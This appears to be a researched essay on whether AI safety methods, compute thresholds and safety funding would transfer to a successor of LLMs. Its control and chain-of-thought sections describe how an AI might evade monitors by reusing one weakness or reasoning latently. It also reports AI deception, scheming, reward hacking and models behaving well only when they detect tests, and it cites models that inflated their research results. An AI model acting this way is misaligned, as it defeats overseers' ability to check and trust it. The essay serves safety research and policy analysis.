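In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue when older ones stopped turning compute into results. He therefore expects a successor to start roughly where LLMs stop and to progress at the same rate.

This fits the smooth records of chess and image recognition, but there is less historical evidence that the rate of progress would stay the same. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, after researchers found a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. If a successor brought a jump, we should also expect faster progress afterwards.

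### Forecasting with several scenarios

A single smooth trend can't represent these possibilities. The last section estimated about a 30% chance that the language-model recipe will be replaced by the end of 2031. The table divides that 30% among three kinds of successor. The division is a rough judgement based on AI's smooth progress so far, the transformer's three-year lead and the weak support for Byrnes's compute estimate.

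| Scenario | Chance by the end of 2031 | Jump ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| The present recipe continues | 70% | None |
| A successor continues the old trend | 18% | Little or none |
| A successor scales better and uses existing data centres | 10% | About three years |
| Brain-like AI needs very little compute | 2% | Ten years or more |

If we count the last jump as ten years, the average jump is half a year, which would put AI slightly ahead of schedule. That average combines an 88% chance of little or no jump with a 12% chance of a jump of at least three years, so a safety plan based on it would not prepare us for either outcome.

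Forecasters can extend this method by drawing thousands of combinations of assumptions instead of choosing four scenarios. Tadepalli (2026) did this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to test whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips or more human researchers, and found that it did in 49% of the draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Tadepalli based the assumptions on recent AI progress, so forecasters would need to add a change of paradigm separately.

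They should also not treat compute growth and efficiency gains as independent. Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate that efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at a low level. A scenario in which companies stop building data centres should therefore include slower algorithmic progress.

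Forecasters should track rival AI methods separately instead of watching only the best system overall. Grace points out that the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Forecasters who followed rocket speeds could have predicted a jump once rockets had enough range, but they could not have predicted it from aircraft records alone. Tracking AI methods separately could likewise reveal a rival to LLMs that was less capable but improving faster. It would help much less with the system Byrnes expects, which might look unimpressive until a few months before it overtook everything else.

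## Which safety research would still work after a change of paradigm?

A safety method transfers to a new kind of AI only if that AI has the features the method relies on. For example, researchers can read a model's reasoning only if it reasons in words, but they can cut off internet access for any model that runs on a computer. Even when a method can be applied to a new system, it may not produce the same results.

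### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, because a network represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Sparse decomposition is meant to separate these concepts. Its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small extra network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands.

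Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features: French (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and legal text (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation as 3 × French + 4 × cooking, or as 5 × legal text. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the total strength of the features. Both reconstructions are exact, but the total strength is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours the second. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly to find out what it represents.

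This calculation doesn't involve attention, so it should work on any neural network that represents concepts in this way. But researchers have developed and tested most interpretability methods on transformers, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early test of transfer by trying three transformer interpretability tools on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV.

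- Steering adds a direction to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. In models with about 3 billion parameters, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in a transformer.
- The tuned lens reads a provisional guess at the next token from each layer. The guesses improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.
- Probes are simple classifiers that read information from activations. The team trained models to give wrong answers when the name "Bob" was in the prompt, and trained probes only on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered truthfully. On harder questions with "Bob", the best type of probe scored 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for a similar transformer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

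Paulo and colleagues didn't test whether researchers could trace circuits, the step-by-step mechanisms behind a model's answers. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) examined one circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, and found a similar one in Mamba. Mamba's version stored information about each token one position later than a transformer would.

They also matched features between a small Mamba model and a small transformer by checking which ones responded to the same tokens. The best match for each feature had an average correlation of 0.74. Two transformers that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data scored 0.76, so the change of architecture made little extra difference. Simple features, such as those for single words or punctuation, matched best. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8,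 and the features that matter most for safety, such as any for deception, are likely to be complex.

Later studies disagree widely. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a transformer's. But the overlap scores ran only from 0.23 to 0.41, where 1 means that two features always respond together. The researchers set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing the scores, and they didn't measure how much overlap to expect by chance. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that only 5% of features were transferable, even though the two models' activations had a similarity of 0.78. Models can therefore look alike overall even when features that seem to match function differently.

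### Hybrid and diffusion models

Hybrids, which combine attention with layers that keep a fixed-size memory, are a more important test now that companies use them in leading models. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) told two small hybrids to answer only in French, then deleted one of their two kinds of memory. With only the attention memory, a model could name the language it was supposed to use but replied to a greeting in English. With only the fixed-size memory, it replied in French. A tool that monitored only attention could find the instruction but not show whether the model was following it.

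The models could look up exact facts only from the attention memory. However, deleting a memory puts a model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) instead used activation patching, which copies internal states from one prompt to another. It traced how twelve models, some hybrids and some ordinary transformers, worked out where a ball was from the facts that it belonged to Alice and that Alice was in the garden.

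The method worked on all twelve models, and attention did most of the final lookup. But in some hybrids, writing a different fact into the fixed-size memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Kale and colleagues couldn't tell from a hybrid's architecture or training whether it would show this effect. Researchers can keep using the method, but they may have to repeat the mapping for each new model.

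Text-diffusion models needed more changes. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to choose whether to train their autoencoders on masked or visible tokens, and had to steer the model at every step as it refined the text. Steering often worked better than in comparable ordinary models, and overall scores in the deepest layers were typically 2 to 10 times as high.

Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 cause a different problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that patching one layer can change which experts later layers use, so it is harder to tell what caused a change in the answer.

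These results are encouraging evidence that safety research would still work after a change of architecture. They are much weaker evidence about a change in the training recipe, because all these models learned mainly by predicting human text. The models are also far smaller than Kimi K3.

### Do different models learn similar representations?

If very different AIs represented the world in similar ways, researchers could translate a new system's activations into concepts they already knew from LLMs. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis (2024) holds that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if the models have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data.

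One way to test whether two models represent things similarly is to give an image model 1,001 photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph, we list the ten others with the most similar activations, then do the same for the captions. If the models were unrelated, the two lists would share 1% of their entries on average, because each list contains ten of the 1,000 other items. A much higher figure would mean that the same things tend to have similar activations in both models.

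Other measures compare all the activations at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of these scores rise when models get wider, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 possible pairs of layers, while two 96-layer models have 9,216, so larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

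Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples to measure how much similarity arises by chance. When they corrected for it, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same examples near each other, but not at the same distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for the best match between layers can itself remove the trend, so overall convergence is still an open question.

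*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but acknowledges that nobody agrees what the models are converging towards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agreed mainly in the layers that process the input, and agreed most on problems they failed to solve. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared design. These scores use a measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so the exact gap may be misleading.

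Different models probably do represent the same inputs as similar, and this could help researchers find a concept such as fraud inside an unfamiliar AI. But most of the evidence comes from models that learned from human text and images. An AI that learned mainly by acting in an environment might form different concepts. Shared concepts also don't imply shared goals, since a locksmith and a burglar can have the same understanding of locks.

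### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input. People or other AI systems can then check what it wrote for signs of misbehaviour.

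*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity". In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said researchers had been lucky that models learned to understand human language and then to reason in it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the AI doing its difficult reasoning in words. In latent reasoning, a model passes activations rather than words from one step to the next, so there may be nothing to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring, and latent reasoning breaks the condition that written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex problems. Monitoring can also fail without a change of architecture. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026)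 lists several ways training can make written reasoning less revealing.

Safety researchers could lose this method long before anyone replaces the language-model paradigm. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique recurrent depth, which usually means running the same layers several times before producing a token. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if the report was true.

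Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report how much their architectures allow models to reason without writing anything down. It proposes using opaque serial depth, a measure defined by researchers at Google DeepMind, which is roughly the number of steps a model can compute in a row without putting any into words. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers has a depth of 100 between tokens, and running those layers ten times before producing each token would raise it to 1,000.

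Some monitoring would still be possible. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, 2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models that reasoned in words, in activations or not at all. They asked each question with and without a hint and tried to detect when the hint had changed the answer. Probes on the activations at the answer were the most consistent method, whether or not the model had reasoned in words. On mathematics problems, reading the written steps could work as well, because the steps often didn't lead to the answer the model gave.

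This is good news for detecting a known problem in a small model. But the researchers trained their probes on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to find. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't easily do.

### Behavioural tests and training

Behavioural tests measure only what a system does, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack or lies to its users. Researchers can rerun them on any AI that can attempt the same tasks. They can also repeat many training experiments on other architectures, as Paulo and colleagues did when they trained Mamba to give wrong answers about eleven subjects.

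The results may be very different, though. Ferreira and colleagues started with one small language model and trained it in several ways to solve school mathematics problems. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer.

| Version of the model | Correct answers without the hint | Correct answers with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% | 58.7% |
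| Latent reasoning (one of two types tested) | 55.5% | 30.7% |

The same hint helped one version and badly hurt another. The training problems contained no hints, so the extra sentence may have confused the latent model. Someone testing how much a model defers to its users could easily have mistaken that confusion for independence.

Researchers would have to check again that tests for general traits, such as flattery or a tendency to deceive, predict behaviour in the new AI. Tests of dangerous abilities would still be informative when a system succeeds, since a system that completes a cyberattack in a test can carry one out. A failure would be less informative, because the testers might not know how to get the best out of an unfamiliar system.

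Training for honesty or intended goals may also depend on what a model has already learned from human text. Developers can, for example, ask a model to report any rules it broke and reward it for accurate reports. Any AI that communicates and learns from feedback could be trained this way. But an LLM has already learned a great deal about honest people from human text, and the training may work by strengthening what it learned. An AI that hadn't learned from such text might learn only which reports earn a reward.

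### Oversight and the theory of agents

AI control is a set of precautions for using an AI that might be working against its developers. The developers limit what the AI can access, record what it does and have a more trusted model check its work. These precautions require only that people can restrict and inspect the AI's actions, so they apply to more kinds of AI than most practical safety research does.

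Measurements of how well control works may not transfer to a new paradigm. Suppose a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each of an LLM's attempts at sabotage. An LLM that needed five successful attempts would have about a 3% chance of avoiding detection. A new kind of AI might find one weakness in the monitor and use it all five times. Control also gets harder if the new AI is much more capable than the models monitoring it, as it might be after a sudden jump in capability.

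Other oversight research tries to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. It relies on the AI learning from people's judgements, as many successors to LLMs would. But most experiments have used LLMs, so there is little evidence about other systems.

Mathematical theories of agents assume even less about how an AI works. A standard example is the off-switch game, in which an AI has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to people. If the AI goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it first lets a person who knows the plan's value decide whether to switch it off, the person stops the plan only when it is bad, which yields 0 instead of −6 and raises the expected value to 5. An AI whose goal is to maximize value to people should therefore let the person decide.

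If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting them decide has an expected value of 5 − 8e, which is better than the alternative only if e is below 37.5%.

The theory would still apply after a change of paradigm, because it holds whether the agent is a transformer, a brain-like system or something nobody has invented yet. But it assumes that the AI's goal is already to satisfy people's preferences, and that the AI is uncertain what those preferences are. Nobody knows how to guarantee this in any learning system, so the practical problem would remain unsolved.

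### Could LLM safety research help with the successor?

Defenders of LLM alignment research give two reasons it would still be useful if the first very dangerous AI were not an LLM. The first is that researchers could rerun evaluations, interpretability methods and training experiments on the new system. Even if the answers changed, they would know which questions to ask and how to set up the experiments, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work.

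The second is indirect transfer. LLMs will probably help to build their successors, so an LLM with bad goals could sabotage the safety work or give the new system goals like its own. A trustworthy LLM could help to align the new system and then monitor it. This argument holds even if the two systems have nothing in common.

Direct and indirect transfer both face good objections. Direct transfer fails where research depends on particular features of LLMs, such as written reasoning, and is less informative if the new AI generalises differently. The new system might also be better at recognising tests or at pretending to share its developers' goals. Indirect transfer is risky because an LLM that is more helpful with safety research will probably also be more helpful with building a dangerous successor.

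An LLM without hostile goals could still be a poor safety researcher. To be a good one, it would have to work hard on problems whose answers are hard to check, and admit when it had failed. When Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, both inflated their results. Indirect transfer is a strong reason to make LLMs more honest about their own research, but a weaker reason to do LLM safety work that doesn't improve that honesty.

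### Byrnes on aligning brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes thinks AI that learns like the human brain would present a different and much harder alignment problem than LLMs do. LLMs learn from human writing to produce the kinds of things people write. He argues that a brain doesn't automatically copy what it sees other people do. A person can know exactly how a fraudster would behave and have no wish to commit fraud, because behaviour also depends on what the person wants.

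In brain-like AI, those wants would come from a reward function, the part of the program that rates outcomes as good or bad. If developers reward the AI whenever it appears honest and punish it whenever they catch it lying, it could learn either to value honesty or to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects the latter by default when rewards depend only on outward behaviour, and he thinks a capable enough AI would then scheme against its developers. He studies how the brain produces compassion and other social instincts, hoping to find a better kind of reward function.

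Continual learning would make this harder. The system would change soon after its pre-release tests, and its features might drift away from the dictionary that researchers had built. Some evidence suggests that dictionaries survive small changes. *DLM-Scope* found that a diffusion model's features stayed stable after further training to follow instructions, but years of learning would change a model much more.

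Developers now train LLMs with more reinforcement learning, which makes them more like the systems that worry Byrnes. Research on how LLMs learn to exploit their rewards should therefore be among the most useful for brain-like AI. Researchers can also test part of his argument now by training small agents without human text and checking whether they learn the intended goal or only how to avoid punishment.

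Byrnes's argument about where an LLM's good behaviour comes from is convincing, and it should lower our confidence that training methods would transfer to a new paradigm. It casts less doubt on control methods, which are designed to work even if the AI has bad goals. But if he is also right about how quickly an AI built on the new paradigm would become superintelligent, developers would have very little time to use control or any other safety method.

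The last two columns of this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Agenda | What it assumes | Evidence on transfer | After a new architecture | After a new training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, probes and steering | A neural network with activations that researchers can read | Work on small recurrent and diffusion models, with some changes | Good | Uncertain |
| Circuit analysis | Parts of the network have roles that researchers can trace | Patching worked on twelve models, but the roles differed | Methods good, findings mixed | Findings poor |
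| Translating between models | Different AIs learn similar representations | Agreement about neighbours, dispute about the rest | Fair | Uncertain |
| Reading written reasoning | Difficult reasoning happens in words | Latent reasoning removes the text | Good or very poor, depending on the design | Poor unless the AI reasons in language |
| Behavioural tests | The AI can attempt the same tasks | Easy to rerun, but one hint had opposite effects | Good | Tests good, old results unreliable |
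| Training for honesty and intended goals | The AI learns from feedback and perhaps from human text | Very little outside LLMs | Good | Uncertain, and poor if Byrnes is right |
| Control | People can restrict and inspect what the program does | Mostly from LLMs | Good | Good unless the AI is far more capable than its monitors |
| Mathematical theory of agents | The AI pursues goals in the way the theory describes | Proofs, but few tests on real systems | Unchanged | Unchanged |
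| Using LLMs to align and monitor successors | LLMs are trustworthy and have time to help | Untested on a real successor | Good | Fair, but poor after a very fast jump |

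## Do rules based on computing power depend on the present paradigm?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety precautions. Lawmakers chose the thresholds with LLMs in mind, so a different kind of AI could be just as dangerous and still fall below them.

### Why regulators count operations

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. A plain transformer needs about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

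Training on this scale is hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 10^26 operations would take 29,000 chips 100 days. The chips would need a large building and tens of megawatts of power, and most of the chips would come from a few suppliers such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

Compute has also been a reasonable guide to capability, at least among the most advanced language models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that lawmakers were relying on this link just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models, such as letting them reason before answering. The compute a model uses to answer questions doesn't count towards a training threshold.

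### How efficiency moves models below the line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. These rules became enforceable in August 2026. The threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the European Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

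California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures.

A more efficient training method can bring a model below these thresholds without making it less capable. The table shows how this would affect the model in the example above.

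| Training method | Operations needed for the same capability | California (10^26) | EU (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 10 times as efficient | 1.2 × 10^25 | Below | Just above |
| 100 times as efficient | 1.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

If efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, as the 2024 estimate suggested, a tenfold gain took about two and a half years on average. The leading companies may use such a gain to build better models, which would stay above the computing threshold. But other developers could use it to match an earlier model without coming under the California law.

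Some frontier models already fall below California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). But a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more, in which case the threshold would still cover the company's strongest systems.

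The disclosure also poses a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute, governments would have to monitor more clusters.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The lower threshold would offset one tenfold gain in efficiency. However, a training run of that size would need only 2,900 chips for 100 days. That many chips can fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, so runs near the new threshold would be much harder to detect.

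### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for building smarter AI but propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

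They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so it is 4, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

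OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence a model gains from being trained to predict a very large body of data. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do.

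Perplexity would deal with the efficiency problem, since the three training methods in the table would produce models with about the same score. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute for this reason. But companies split text into tokens differently and use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict computer code kept out of training.

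The proposal is still an outline. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but OpenAI hasn't given a number or said who would check compliance.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed work on shared measures. But he thinks loss would be a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

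| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The two measures have also diverged in the other direction. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss began falling about 4 to 10 times faster in early 2026, while capability scores did not accelerate comparably.

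Kaplan also argues that loss would be easy to game. A company could change the last stage of pre-training, or add a second training objective, and make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a worse capability score, by contrast, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests.

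His remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the reward for any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers intended. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

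That evidence is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. The largest model was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better only when it detected one. Stronger pre-training also has a safety drawback, because it lets models do more without writing down their reasoning.

The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are much more convincing, and they rule out using loss as the only limit. Pachocki's proposed limits would combine loss with other measurements, though, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning.

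### Measuring an AI that doesn't predict text

Perplexity would keep working if companies replaced only attention, since a hybrid model still gives a probability for each next token. Text-diffusion models are harder to compare because they train on a different objective. A system like AlphaZero would give no probabilities for text, and a world model that learned from video might not either.

Researchers could train such a system to predict text just to get a score, but the score might be misleading. An excellent engineer would probably be worse than a small language model at guessing the exact next token in a program. A system that thought more like the engineer could therefore comply with a perplexity limit and still be very dangerous. Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that modern AI's intelligence comes from prediction, so the argument would be much weaker if a successor's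 intelligence came from something else.

Compute is less tied to the paradigm, since any program's operations can be counted. But under a new method, the same count would correspond to different capabilities. Regulators know roughly what an LLM trained with 10^25 operations can do, and they would have no such record for the new method. They would have to set a new threshold from the method's first few results, when its advantage might still look small.

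### If a graphics card were enough

Steven Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need so little compute that thresholds would be almost useless. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that once researchers develop it, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks governments would then gain only a little from knowing where large data centres are and what code they run.

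He doesn't think governments could stop the research earlier either. He expects the key work to come from people who experiment with small models and publish their results online, and he considers regulating them so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. Campaigns against LLMs could even help these researchers, who can present their methods as a safer alternative.

If Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics card would be enough, lowering the thresholds wouldn't help. A card that performed 10^14 operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^21 in a year, which is about 3,000 times below the EU's threshold and 30,000 times below California's. A threshold low enough to cover that card would also apply to ordinary owners of gaming computers.

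Defenders of compute rules can reply that this case is unlikely. Under the earlier estimates, brain-like AI of this kind has about a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, and in the other scenarios the leading developers would probably still train their best systems in large data centres. Byrnes himself accepts that people should plan for the possibility that LLMs reach superintelligence, and he thinks slightly helpful regulation is still worth having.

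Governments can also revise the rules. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough. These powers work well for gradual gains in efficiency but poorly for a sudden jump. The Commission left a 2023 threshold in place for years while models changed a great deal, and it might not have that long to respond to the jump Byrnes expects.

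Compute rules are therefore worth keeping for the next few years, but they can't be the main protection against a method that needs very little compute for training. They might still limit how many copies of the resulting system anyone could run, since running millions of copies would take large data centres even if training one didn't.

### Rules based on capability and conduct

Other rules depend less on how an AI works.

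| Rule | What brings a system under it | Would it cover a successor to LLMs? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Only if training still takes a lot of compute |
| Perplexity limit | How well the system predicts text | Only if it learns mainly by predicting text |
| Capability limit | Results on tests | Yes, if testers know how to get its best performance |
| Delay before using a new model for AI research | Completion of a new frontier model | Yes, if its developer recognises how capable it is |
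| Transparency and high-risk rules | How people use the system | Yes, once people use it |

Kaplan wants a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. None of these requires a model to predict text. The delay in the table is a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new internal model to advance AI (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

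Some rules on conduct are already law. The law firm Cobalt notes that the AI Act's transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Rules on use would apply to almost any kind of AI, but usually only after a company had put it on the market. That would be too late for a system that was dangerous while still in the laboratory. Capability tests can come earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give outside evaluators access to their unreleased models.

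Those evaluators would still miss a small group working elsewhere. A law requiring developers to report any system that passed a specified test of dangerous capability would cover that group too, however little compute it used. But regulators would have no large data centre to alert them to the group, so they would have to rely on it to run the test and report the result.

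## How should safety funding be divided between the present paradigm and others?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen organisations that together expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, though that total counts some money twice. Much of the research they fund concerns LLMs, and some of it would be of little use if a different kind of AI replaced LLMs. How much funders should spend on preparing for a successor depends on how likely one is and how much LLM research would help with it.

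### A model with two research agendas

Suppose one safety agenda helps only if the first dangerous AI is an LLM, and another helps only if it comes from a successor paradigm. Suppose also that returns to funding are logarithmic, so each doubling of an agenda's budget adds the same amount of safety. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

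If p is the probability that the first dangerous AI is an LLM, and x is the share of money that goes to the LLM agenda, the expected value is

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

A little more money for the LLM agenda adds value at a rate of p/x, and a little more for the successor agenda adds it at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − x). If these rates differ, funders can gain by moving money to the agenda with the higher rate. The rates are equal when x = p, so the best share of funding for each agenda equals the probability of its paradigm.

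With a 70% chance that present methods persist, the best split is 70/30. If 95% of the money goes to the LLM agenda and 5% to the successor agenda, an extra dollar is worth 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, for the LLM agenda and 0.3/0.05, or 6, for the successor agenda. Moving to 70/30 would do as much good as making the whole budget 38% larger, and shifting the first five percentage points would bring just over half of that gain.

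The 30% figure is the earlier estimate of the chance that a successor replaces the language-model recipe by the end of 2031, so it suits people who expect dangerous AI at about that time. At the same yearly rate, the chance would be 13% by the end of 2028 and 51% by the end of 2036. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon should therefore spend a larger share of safety funding on LLMs.

### Which assumptions change the answer

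Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the 70% probability.

| Change to the model | Best share for the successor agenda |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Returns follow a square root, so they fall more slowly | 16% |
| A dollar of LLM research is worth 20 cents of successor research after a shift | 13% |
| A dollar of LLM research is worth 30 cents or more after a shift | 0% |
| Half of what a successor needs can come only from dedicated research | 15% |
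| Safety money matters three times as much after a shift | 56% |
| Safety money matters a third as much after a shift | 13% |
| Successor research is a tenth as productive per dollar | 30% |
| There is a 50% chance that all early successor research proves irrelevant | 18% |

The best division of funding depends most on how much LLM safety research would transfer to a successor paradigm. If each dollar of LLM research is worth t dollars of successor research after a shift, the best share for LLMs rises from p to p/(1 − t). With p at 0.7, that share reaches 95% when t is 0.26. When t is 0.30, still a fairly modest rate of transfer, the successor agenda should get nothing.

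But this calculation treats the two kinds of research as interchangeable. If Steven Byrnes is right that brain-like AI would need a new kind of reward function, no amount of work on LLM features would supply one. In the table's fifth row, LLM research is assumed to provide half of what a successor needs, and dedicated research the other half. On that assumption, the successor agenda should get 15%, however much money goes to LLMs.

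The stakes should be measured by how much safety money could reduce the danger. A successor might be far more dangerous than an LLM, but safety work on it would still be a poor use of money if nobody could make it safer. For stakes alone to justify spending only 5% on successors, safety money would have to matter about an eighth as much after a shift.

Even if the difficulty of studying an AI that doesn't exist makes successor research only a tenth as productive, the best split stays at 70/30, because a logarithm turns the factor of ten into a constant that doesn't depend on x. Difficulty reduces the best share for successor research only if it makes early work likely to be useless altogether, for example because researchers prepared for the wrong successor.

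Moderate changes can also reverse the result when combined. With 15% transfer and a 50% chance that early successor research proves irrelevant, all the money should go to LLMs, although neither change alone would justify that. The model's case for spending anything on successors is therefore much weaker than the gap between 0.74 and 6 suggests.

### Where the money and staff go now

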